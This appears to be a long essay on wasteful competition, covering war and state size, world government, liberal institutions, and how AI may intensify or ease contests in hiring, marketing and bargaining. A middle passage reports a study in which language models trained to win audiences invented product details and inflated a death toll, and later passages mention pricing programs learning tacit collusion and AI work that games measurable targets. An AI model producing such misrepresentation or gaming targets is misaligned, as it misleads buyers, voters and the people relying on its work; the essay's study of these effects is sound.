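Larger states can reduce losses because a larger share of their people live far from a border. A square territory 10 kilometres across has 40 kilometres of border around 100 square kilometres. One that is 100 kilometres across has 400 kilometres of border around 10,000 square kilometres, a tenth as much border per square kilometre. If raids cause the same damage along each kilometre of border, merging the small territories into large ones cuts losses by 90 percent. Fighting would have to become ten times as destructive per kilometre of border to cancel this gain.

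In Europe, war did become far more destructive. According to Tilly, the great powers fought 34 wars in the sixteenth century and 15 in the first three quarters of the twentieth, but their battle deaths rose from under 3,000 a year to more than 223,000. That is a rise from roughly 5 to roughly 40 deaths a year per 100,000 of their people. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that western Europe's murder rate fell over about the same period from around 20 to about 1 per 100,000. By this crude comparison, deaths in battle rose by more than murders fell, as Rousseau would have expected.

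The comparison leaves out civilian war deaths, private wars between lords and most civil wars. It also ends soon after the two world wars. Since 1945, great powers have fought each other directly only in Korea, although Russia has lost huge numbers of soldiers in Ukraine.

States compare better over a longer period. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker estimates that 27 societies without states averaged about 500 war deaths a year per 100,000 people. His figure for the whole world in the twentieth century is about 60, including deaths from genocides and famines that governments caused. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of the world's people in six years, or roughly 500 per 100,000 a year, which is about the average rate in the 27 societies.

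Some anthropologists object that such samples contain too many warlike societies, which researchers often studied after colonists had unsettled them. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that the share of people who die in war falls as populations grow, whether or not the society has a state. One reason is that a large population sends a smaller share of its people to fight. States may therefore be no more peaceful by nature than other societies, even though a smaller share of their people die in war.

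Losses to war seem to have fallen over the very long run, risen in Europe between about 1500 and 1945, and fallen again since. The average could still mislead, because larger rivals can fight rare but enormous wars. Suppose small groups lose 0.5 percent of their people to war every year. Large states lose 0.05 percent in a normal year, but each year there is some chance of a war that kills half of everyone. The large states do better on average only if that chance is below 0.9 percent, or about one in 110. Nobody can be sure that the yearly chance of nuclear war has always been that low.

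### The singleton and two alternatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a kind of world order that would end the sequence, which he called a singleton. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent internal and external threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. Bostrom also included a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement, so a singleton need not have a central government.

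Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks how people could avoid what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

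A world government could prevent wasteful competition by banning practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. States might create such a government by agreement, or one state might grow powerful enough to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. If only one large country had a similar burst of growth today, its share might rise from 15 percent to 95 percent.

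Strong coordination among independent parties could also end the sequence. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, moved to the next one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they can hide their strength and have no court to enforce their agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. The other could avoid the war by handing over 60 percent of the disputed land, but the first country would then be stronger and could demand more. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke their word.

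A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary. If a community needs few resources to hold off any attacker, it can ignore competition and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life because for a long time no farmers could reach them by ship.

Assadi reasons that people have no obvious way to stop competition from deciding the future if there is no world government, coordination is not strong, and defence is not strong enough. The chance that all three conditions are absent is therefore the minimum chance of an evolutionary future. Suppose the chance that no world government will form is 0.5, the chance that strong coordination also fails if none forms is 0.6, and the chance that defence is not strong enough if both are missing is 0.5. Multiplying these gives a minimum chance of 0.15.

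| What the future has | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A world government | 1 − 0.5 | 0.50 |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Neither of those, but strong defence | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| None of the three | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.15 |

The minimum is 0.15, but the true figure could be much higher, because each condition only makes it possible to resist competition. A world government might form and still fail to restrain competition, or it might break up after a million years. If there is also a 20 percent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the minimum under Assadi's method falls to 0.12.

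The second and third chances depend on the earlier failures. Whatever prevents a world government, such as deep distrust among the great powers, would probably make treaties harder too. Raising the 0.6 to 0.8 for this reason increases the minimum to 0.20. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be below 22 percent to bring the minimum under 1 percent. Assadi uses the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, and doesn't defend any particular numbers.

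On these invented numbers, if no world government forms, people still have a 70 percent chance of finding another way to restrain competition. This partly depends on definitions, because Bostrom would count sufficiently strong and permanent norms as a singleton. Defence is the clearer exception, since it can protect many separate communities without any agreement among them. The calculation ignores truces that save a great deal for a century and then fail, so it has little bearing on the weak form of the displacement argument.

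### Rivals who would refuse any truce

Coordination is easier when competition leaves all the rivals worse off, because they all have a reason to agree to spend less. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed rivals who don't want to spend less. He argues that some values have a built-in advantage in some contests, and he thinks Alexander's essay fails to separate this problem from the first.

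His main example is a value system he compares to locusts, because it wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. If it were spreading through space alongside a civilization that wants to fill galaxies with happy lives, the locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The civilization couldn't copy them without destroying the galaxies it wants to fill. It could bargain with an ordinary selfish rival, even one that wanted to turn every galaxy into paper clips, because both would lose by burning the galaxies, but the locusts have no such reason to stop.

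In the first section's payoff table, rivals that both compete each spend 2 to get 3, so a truce saves each 2. A rival that doesn't count its spending as a loss gets 3 either way, so it gains nothing from a truce, and one that enjoys the spending prefers the contest.

Good values might also handicap people in milder ways, if they refuse to lie, stop to reflect before acting, or spend resources on protecting the weak. Carlsmith's remedy is to keep more competitive and harmful values from arising or becoming powerful, which could mean limits on creating new minds, settling space or building weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to stop them overthrowing him. Someone would have to hold enough power to enforce the limits, and might use it to rule as a tyrant or stop all change. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal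 of such restraint.

A questioner at the talk suggested banning locust-like values and allowing everything else. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would help if the danger were that narrow, but said people would first have to check the other ways good values might lose.

One reply to Carlsmith's talk argues that defence is probably stronger than attack in space. If so, whoever reached a galaxy first could hold it easily, and locusts would keep only what they reached first. The commenter puts the chance of this at about 80 percent and concludes that leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people feel so sure about wars nobody has ever fought. The same commenter adds that a small group might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. Preventing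 it would require policing everywhere, however well each galaxy could defend itself. On the discussion site LessWrong, another reader of the talk noted that secure borders can also protect a cruel regime from anyone who might want to stop it.

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) takes a more hopeful view of competition. Groups that cooperate tend to beat individuals who don't, so competition can favour kindness, fairness and anger at cheats. When one competitor becomes too successful, others gain by combining against it. Beren expects this to work when many parties have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, remember who cheated and can gain from trade. On this view, a world authority would remove the balance of power that gave people a reason to cooperate.

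How people treat the weak is a reason not to rely on this. People cooperate well with partners who can help or hurt them, but they keep billions of farm animals in bad conditions. Citizens might become similarly powerless if states no longer needed their work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. Competition among many states could be worse for citizens.

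### The fight to control a world authority

Control of a world government would itself be a very large prize. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, two equal factions would together spend half of what control was worth to each of them. If the winner could take everything, this spending might be more than their countries used to spend on rivalry with each other.

Uniting a large territory under one government doesn't guarantee small losses from fighting. After Rome pacified the Mediterranean, its generals fought over the throne, and more than twenty men held or claimed it between 235 and 284. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a civil war in China, killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, more than nearly any war between states.

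Under a constitution, courts, protected rights and local self-government can limit what a faction gains by taking power, and elections let factions compete with campaigns instead of armies. India and the United States each govern hundreds of millions of people this way. Nobody knows whether such rules would hold under a world authority, because the losers would have no outside power to turn to for help.

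Assadi worries more about a world tyranny that never ends. Today people can compare their government with others, and a badly run country falls behind its neighbours. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a world dictatorship would face neither pressure. It could avoid almost all change, since it would have no neighbours to fall behind. Even a well-meaning world government might slowly decay without rivals to expose its mistakes. Assadi therefore thinks coordination among many governments may be more promising.

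### The case for liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy will probably handle the far future better than any radical new order. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but then predicted a crisis that never came. They think it was avoided because voters and markets responded in ways nobody could have planned.

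One scenario is a civilization spread over many planets, with governments at several levels. The more territory a government covers, the fewer rules it makes, and the top level makes only those needed for peaceful relations. This differs from both open rivalry and a powerful central state, but it would still need some way to enforce the top level's rules.

Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument on this question is that elections let people correct mistakes. Voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and they only need to know that things are going badly, not which policy is best. This matters more when the future is uncertain and rulers could stay in power for centuries. Goldstein and Salib also note that earlier predictions of permanent rule relied on a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed,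 and they see little reason for democratic groups to hand one their power.

They illustrate the danger of aiming too high with an invented example. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, with a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the future reaches 50 percent of its best possible value, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The attempt is worth 10 percent on average, while keeping markets and democracy gives 45 percent for certain. The group would need a 90 percent chance of success to break even. The result depends on the figures, but the same comparison applies to any proposal for a world authority based on how good it could be.

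Democracy also changes what rulers gain from rivalry. A king can reward a few nobles with conquered land, but a leader who needs millions of votes can't win them all with private favours and does better by providing things that everyone shares. Money saved by an arms treaty could pay for such things. This reasoning gives some support to Rousseau's hope that nations would fight less than kings, and political scientists have found that established democracies very rarely go to war with each other.

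Goldstein and Salib disagree with Carlsmith about whether good futures require powerful people with good values. They argue that markets can serve others well even when the participants are selfish. Carlsmith had already answered at his talk that markets serve whoever has money. If unconscious machines that wanted staples and paper clips had most of the money, the market would work very well for them. Goldstein and Salib concede that this matters more if a good life requires something beyond getting what one wants.

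The paper's case is weaker between states than within them. Elections and courts work inside countries partly because a government can enforce the results, and the paper gives no comparable way to restrain a hostile power that has never joined the federation. No institution has ever dominated the world, so there is no historical example of a permanent world tyranny or of a world authority keeping the peace.

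### If other civilizations exist

Even a successful world authority might only move the competition to a higher level. Assadi mentions that the same problem would return whenever civilizations from different planets met. At Carlsmith's talk, a questioner asked whether people who had given up some competitive strength to protect what they valued would lose to aliens who had not. Carlsmith said they would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race if the aliens were fully developed and cared only about power. But he guesses that life is so rare that nobody else lives within reach.

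A world authority could prepare by keeping some defences, which would use up some of the resources that peace had saved. Someone who holds the strong form could still say that competition had only paused until the first meeting, but if that meeting came after 100 million years, people would have avoided the waste of war for all that time.

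## Does AI create or intensify wasteful contests in the economy?

A world authority could stop wars, but the people living under it would still compete for jobs, customers and rank. AI could make that competition more wasteful in two ways. It makes competing easier in contests that already exist, such as applying for jobs, so everyone can do more of it. It may also make ordinary goods so cheap that people spend more of their money on positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than others.

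### When effort gets cheaper

Suppose two sides fight a lawsuit over $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work (a Tullock contest with r = 1). In equilibrium, each side spends $25,000 on 50 hours of legal work at $500 an hour. If AI cuts the price to $50 an hour for both sides, each still spends $25,000 but gets 500 hours of work. Neither side saves money or becomes more likely to win, and the court has ten times as much to read.

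Cheaper effort therefore burdens whoever judges the contest, and it also makes limits on effort more valuable. A rule limiting each side to 50 hours' worth of argument would have saved nothing before AI, but with AI it would cut each side's bill to $2,500.

Cheaper effort can also bring in more rivals. Suppose only two firms could afford to prepare a bid for a contract, and AI lets eight more do so. With r still at 1, total spending on bids rises from half of the contract's value to 90 percent, the same share that the ten boat owners spent racing for fish.

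In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell considers what happens as such effort becomes very plentiful. Trammell defines contest goods as things that people, firms or governments want more of than their rivals have, such as legal services, marketing, cybersecurity and weapons. If only each side's share of the total matters, doubling the supply roughly halves the price, and the share of the economy spent on the contest stays the same. That share could fall for legal services if, beyond some point, the evidence decides the case and more argument doesn't help. It could keep rising for the military if very large forces leave so little to luck that the bigger spender almost always wins. In the contest formula, r falls in the legal example and rises in the military one.

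### Job applications that no longer tell employers much

A person can usually apply only once for each job, so AI saves applicants time on every letter. But employers used to learn something about applicants from the time they put into a letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers learned this way on Freelancer.com, a website for one-off jobs. Freelancers apply for coding jobs there with a short written proposal and a price, which ranged from $30 to $250 in the data. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and the site's click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. They could also identify proposals that came from an AI writing tool the site introduced in April 2023.

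Before such tools were common, a proposal that fit the job better by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Good proposals took effort to write, and freelancers who put more effort into them were more likely to complete the job, so employers had good reason to value them. Economists call such a proposal a costly signal. It works when able workers find the effort easier than others do, so that mostly able workers make it.

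Once AI tools were widespread, employers were willing to pay much less for a proposal tailored to the job. Among proposals written with the freelancing site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write, and good tailoring no longer predicted that the freelancer would finish the job.

To find out how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before AI. They then simulated that market with proposals that take no effort to write and reveal nothing about the applicant.

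| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hires from the ablest fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| Hires from the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | up by less than 1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Able freelancers tend to charge more, so they lose work when employers have little besides price to judge them by. The combined loss is small, partly because freelancers no longer spend time on proposals. By this estimate, writing proposals by hand was barely worth the effort. AI reduced the effort in this contest but made its results worse, which is not the harm people usually fear.

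The table describes a simulation, so it does not show that employers now hire people who are less able by these amounts. Real proposals probably still carry some information. The figures also come from a market for small coding jobs, where employers know little else about the applicants. A hospital hiring a surgeon learns much less from the cover letter.

### More applicants and more filters

Evidence from 2026 also covers ordinary jobs. Workday, which sells hiring software, reported in October that the median filled job had attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. The same report found that 84 percent of job seekers had used AI in their search, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). LinkedIn's chief executive said that people were sending 30 percent more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn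 CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*).

AI is probably not the only cause of the increase in applications. When jobs are hard to find, people apply for more of them, even without new tools. The extra reading is also modest for a typical job, since eleven more applications take less than an hour at five minutes each. Some employers get far more. In New Zealand, a manager at the software company Employment Hero described employers overwhelmed by large numbers of candidates and unsuitable applications. Edmunds (2026), in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*, reports the company's finding that 44 percent of the workforce had at some point heard nothing back while looking for a job.

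Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said that people used to check whether they were eligible before applying, and that AI tools let them skip this step. The more AI-written applications the recruiters thought they were getting, the more they felt they needed AI to filter them. Some had begun to distrust applications that matched the job description too closely, and fell back on gut instinct. An honest applicant with a well-written letter can lose out as a result.

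When employers use AI to filter applications, they also give applicants a new way to compete. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this happens even when candidates are equally good. An applicant can then gain by finding out which model the employer's software favors, though this gives the employer no information about the applicant's work.

In *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, Walker (2026) reports that hiring now takes longer and that automatic rejections and AI interviews are eroding applicants' trust. Workday's figures are only partly consistent with this, because the time to fill a job barely changed, at about 60 days.

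Employers could stop reading cover letters and judge applicants on their records alone. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who sees each applicant's qualifications and work history but has to rely on the applicant's own account of everything else. Applicants can polish that account, and some are much better at it than others. As those differences grow, the best rule for society gets closer to hiring on the record alone. Under Qian and Yu's two-track alternative, applicants with strong records get in directly, and some applicants whose records would exclude them can still get in on the strength of their own account.

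Hiring people on their past record would have worked badly on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. It also moves competition earlier, because people have more reason to collect qualifications and good reviews. How wasteful that is depends on what they learn while collecting them. Giving applicants a limited number of signals, like the ones medical students now attach to residency applications, would restore some of the information without making anyone write more.

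### Language models trained to win an audience

Sellers, politicians and people who post on social media can use AI to compete for attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training language models to win such contests, using two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The training worked as follows, with sales as the example.

1. The model reads a real description of an electronic product from Amazon and writes two sales pitches for it.
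2. A simulated audience of 20 people compares the pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays each of them from a short biography, explains what that person thinks and picks a pitch.
3. El and Zou train the model to write more like the pitch that most of the audience chose. In one version they also train it to predict the audience's comments.

The trained model then competed against the original on 1,024 products it had not been trained on. For elections, it wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and for social media, it wrote posts about news articles. El and Zou used GPT-4o to flag false or harmful content. The next table shows the results of the training that included comments. In the last two columns, false content means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in elections and social media.

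| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description named no material. In another, it raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

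The percentages in the paper's abstract make the increases sound larger because the starting rates were low. A 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing means Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3 percent rise in sales, which came from the other training method. Four extra misleading pitches can't explain a 55.9 percent win rate, so most of the improvement must have come from writing that the test didn't flag.

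That improvement can still be wasteful. If every seller trains a model in the same way, each will again win half the time, and buyers will have read more persuasive pitches for the same products. This is the pattern Alexander described. The value that competitors give up here is accuracy, though they gave up only a little of it in this experiment.

El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), very close to the simulated figure. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover that a watch case wasn't silicone and return it. Real customers can punish a seller who lies, and a model trained on their purchases, returns and reviews might learn to lie less.

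The results on deception also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models won by a slightly larger margin on average. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore better for exaggerated marketing and populism than for disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

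When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system blocked the job. They report no similar block on training for sales or social media. A campaign can instead train a freely downloadable model, as the two researchers did, so OpenAI's rule restricts its own customers but doesn't stop campaigns from competing this way.

Buyers may soon use AI agents to shop for them. Simulated buyers would then closely resemble the real ones, so sellers would have reason to train their models against them. A buyer's agent could also check every claim against the manufacturer's description, which few people have the patience to do.

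### Standing on tiptoe

AI could also increase waste by making people richer. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can give everyone more food and clothing but cannot give everyone a top job or a house in the best street. He introduced the term positional goods for such things. As people satisfy their other wants, they spend more on positional goods and are frustrated, because their neighbours are doing the same. Hirsch compared them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. Education works partly this way. If most applicants have a degree, employers may ask for a higher one to narrow the field.

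Spending on positional goods isn't always wasteful. Suppose ten families want the only house on a beach and their incomes double. They bid the price up to twice what it was, the seller gets the extra money, and nobody uses more labour or materials. Waste arises when families compete by producing something, for example if each adds a floor to its house to see over the others.

Robert Frank, an American economist, has argued since the 1980s that such waste is large. In a 2005 paper he asked readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He found that most people choose the smaller house. Offered four weeks of holiday where others get six, or two weeks where others get one, most prefer the four weeks. People care more about how their house compares with others' than about how their holiday does, so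 they work too much to buy bigger houses and take too little holiday.

In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put similar choices to staff and students at Harvard's school of public health. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that rank matters a good deal, though not to everyone.

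### Frank's tax on spending

Frank's remedy is a progressive tax on consumption. A family would report its income, subtract what it saved, and pay tax on the rest above a generous allowance, at rates that rise with spending. At a rate of 50 percent, a $100,000 car would cost a rich buyer $150,000. If all the buyers in a social circle chose cheaper cars, each would keep the same rank, and the government could spend the revenue on things everyone uses.

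In the contest formula, the tax works for a slightly different reason. Suppose two equal rivals each spend 25 on display to win a prize worth 100. As with the costlier sales visits after the advertising ban, a tax that doubles the price of display doesn't change how much each rival pays. But half of each payment is now tax, so together the rivals use up 25 in labour and materials instead of 50, and the government gets the other 25.

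A broad tax leaves fewer ways to compete than a narrow one. In 1990 the United States put a 10 percent tax on expensive yachts, cars, jewellery, furs and private planes, and it repealed most of the tax three years later after complaints from boatbuilders. Anyone who gave up a yacht because of such a tax could buy a bigger house instead, whereas Frank's tax would cover both purchases.

The tax would not cover savings, so people could compete over who is richest. Trammell thinks the rich already do this in part, by owning admired companies or climbing the lists of the wealthiest people. He expects people who compete this way to hold a growing share of the world's wealth because they save more. Frank would welcome some of this shift from spending to saving, since savings pay for factories and research. But a contest to own the most could concentrate political power, which the tax was not designed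 to prevent.

Other objections apply whether or not the tax displaces anything. Some people want a large kitchen because they cook, but they pay the same tax as people who want one to impress the neighbours. Rich buyers who wanted to be first also helped pay for the early development of cars and mobile phones. The case for the tax gets stronger if people spend a growing share of their money on rank, and weaker if cheap AI leads mainly to new products that people enjoy for their own sake.

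### More contests with their own prizes

A more hopeful view is that people compete in many separate contests. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a set of fields, each with its own rules and rankings. A junior academic, for example, doesn't usually envy a hedge fund manager. The internet helped fans of marble racing find each other, and Willemyns suggests that AI could create more such fields by making it cheap to produce things for a small audience.

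Contest theory supports this view under certain conditions. Suppose 100 equal people compete for prestige worth 100 in total, with r = 1 in every contest.

| How the people compete | Total spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| One contest with a prize of 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Ten contests of ten people, each with a prize of 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Fifty contests of two people, each with a prize of 2 | 50 | 50 |

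Splitting the contest saves effort because each person has fewer rivals. People do better still if new fields add to the total prestige, which seems possible, since being the best at marble racing doesn't reduce the best chess player's prestige. More contests can therefore mean less waste when each has its own prize, unlike in the displacement argument, where new arenas are new ways of winning the same prize.

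Willemyns also warns that even a tiny field can have a steep ranking, so the best fountain pen reviewer might get nearly the whole audience. A small lead then matters more, which the formula represents with a higher r. With r = 2, the fifty pairs in the last row would spend all 100.

People also can't leave every contest by taking up a hobby. A champion marble racer still needs somewhere to live and may want to get a child into a good school. Willemyns notes that wealth, and to some extent fame, carries over from one field to another. The reply works best for admiration among people with shared interests and worst for land, jobs and school places.

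### What stays scarce

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that as people get richer, they will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer wants. Examples include teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He compares the change to the decline of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. People could only eat so much, so they spent their extra income on other things.

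Much of this spending would have nothing to do with rank. A patient who values a nurse's attention loses nothing when another patient gets it too. But Imas thinks part of the appeal of human work is that others can't have it, and he expects this desire to be hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned a random group of others could not get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In later work with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of an art print made by a human and 21 percent to one made with AI.

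An economy can't produce more exclusivity for everyone, because a good is exclusive only if some people go without it. If people in a rich economy spend heavily on exclusivity, Hirsch's worry is justified. The experiments measured what people would pay for single items, so they don't show how much of a household's budget would go to exclusivity.

Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share of spending, because inventors keep producing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but their descendants bought cars and smartphones. Coca-Cola's original drink has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth as companies introduced other drinks. Trammell expects AI to speed up the introduction of new products,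 since it can invent them as well as make them.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both economists in June 2026, Imas agreed that new products could win out if they arrived fast enough. He said economists lack the data to tell because, for most services, they have not measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved.

The debate was about workers' future share of income, but the answer also matters for waste. A steady supply of new products gives people something to buy besides rank, but it would not end contests over influence. Trammell told Patel that rich people might enter an arms race over what others believe and how society is run, in which nobody ever has enough.

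### How much AI activity is wasteful?

Many uses of AI keep their value when everyone has them. A translation is just as useful to a reader if other readers have translations too, and a new medicine works just as well if a neighbour also takes it. Using AI to write software or cut a factory's costs can help one firm beat another, but customers also get better or cheaper products. But a more persuasive sales pitch for the same product loses most of its value to the seller once competitors have one as well. Some uses are mixed. A student with an AI tutor may learn more chemistry and also win a medical school place that would have gone to someone else.

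None of the studies in this section estimates what share of AI activity is wasteful. Economic statistics are little help because they count spending in a contest as output. If both sides of a lawsuit buy more legal work and the verdict stays the same, measured output can rise even though only the people they pay benefit.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a related danger. In its model, AI agents can do more and more work, but people have limited time to check it. Firms have an incentive to use unchecked work, some of which meets a measurable target without giving anyone what they wanted. The result could be a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and falling real benefits. The share of work that people can check is a theoretical quantity in this model. It would not measure contest waste, because an AI-written sales pitch may do exactly what the seller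 wanted and still only take a customer from someone else.

Studies of individual users can overstate AI's benefits for the same reason. If a random half of job applicants get an AI tool and are hired more often, the tool looks valuable, even though every extra job they get is one another applicant loses. Researchers would learn more by giving the tool to everyone in some job markets and nobody in others, then comparing how well the people hired do their jobs and how many hours applicants and employers spend on hiring. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which substitutes for that experiment in one small market, the net loss is about 1 percent.

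## Does AI make agreements easier to reach and keep?

AI could let both sides of a lawsuit write ten times as much argument, but it could also help them settle before they file any of it. Economists use the term transaction costs for the expense of finding someone to deal with, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents (software that acts on someone's behalf) to make most of this work very cheap. Truces between rivals have the same kinds of costs, so cheaper bargaining, monitoring and enforcement should make more of them worth signing.

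### Cheaper bargaining

Suppose the owners of the thousand fish farms had to negotiate in pairs before they could all agree to filter their waste, settling questions such as how much of one farm's waste drifts towards the other. There are 499,500 pairs, so at $100 a pair the talks would cost about $50 million. A clean lake is worth $700,000 a month to the owners together, so they would need almost six years to recover the cost. At 10 cents a pair, they would need about two days.

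Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents can start negotiating earlier than people, negotiate for longer and handle many negotiations at once. They also expect agents to make central matches practical in more markets. The match that ended the race to hire young doctors requires everyone to rank their options, which is hard when there are thousands. An agent that can predict its user's preferences could do the ranking. AI could therefore help people allocate a prize without giving them a reason to race for it.

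The same patience could also delay agreements. People often settle because they are tired of haggling, but AI agents don't get tired. New arenas may open faster too. If AI halves both the time rivals need to agree and the time before the next arena appears, truces will cover the same share of the time as before. The time to agree will probably fall less between governments, because parliaments would still have to ratify a treaty even if software drafted it overnight.

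Some of the agreements that AI makes easier will be against the public's interest. In a 2020 study that Shahidi and colleagues cite, Emilio Calvano and three other economists let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Without exchanging messages, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price. Buyers' AI agents push prices down by comparing every seller, though sellers may respond by making their prices harder to compare.

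### What AI agents do in social dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which arrangements lead AI agents to cooperate in *CoopEval*. They used six language models from 2024 and 2025, all since overtaken, and told each to earn as many points as it could. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player does better by not cooperating. One was a prisoners' dilemma in which both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they compete. If only one competes, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

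In some versions the models could propose contracts, vote on them and then decide whether to accept the winner. Suppose the contract makes a player who competes alone pay 2 to the other player. Then competing against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, so both cooperate. In other versions the models could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to compete if only one does, because nobody loses by delegating.

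The next table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain achieved | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with a record of their partners' behaviour too | 23% | not tested |
| New partners, with a record of their own behaviour | 32% | not tested |
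| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement, nearly all the models competed nearly all the time. With a contract, mediator or lasting partner, the models that cooperated earned the most, so selection favoured cooperation. Selection had the opposite effect on Alexander's rats, eliminating every sect that kept its art.

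The gains were not always equal. Under contracts, one version of Google's Gemini averaged 114 percent of the points it would have earned under full cooperation, while Anthropic's Claude averaged 56 percent. A model could exceed 100 percent because players could use contracts to transfer points to each other. People who bargain through AI agents may therefore compete to have the better negotiator.

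*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) also found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading, this time in a more complicated game of trading and navigation. Some of the contracts were computer code, and others were in plain language that somebody had to interpret.

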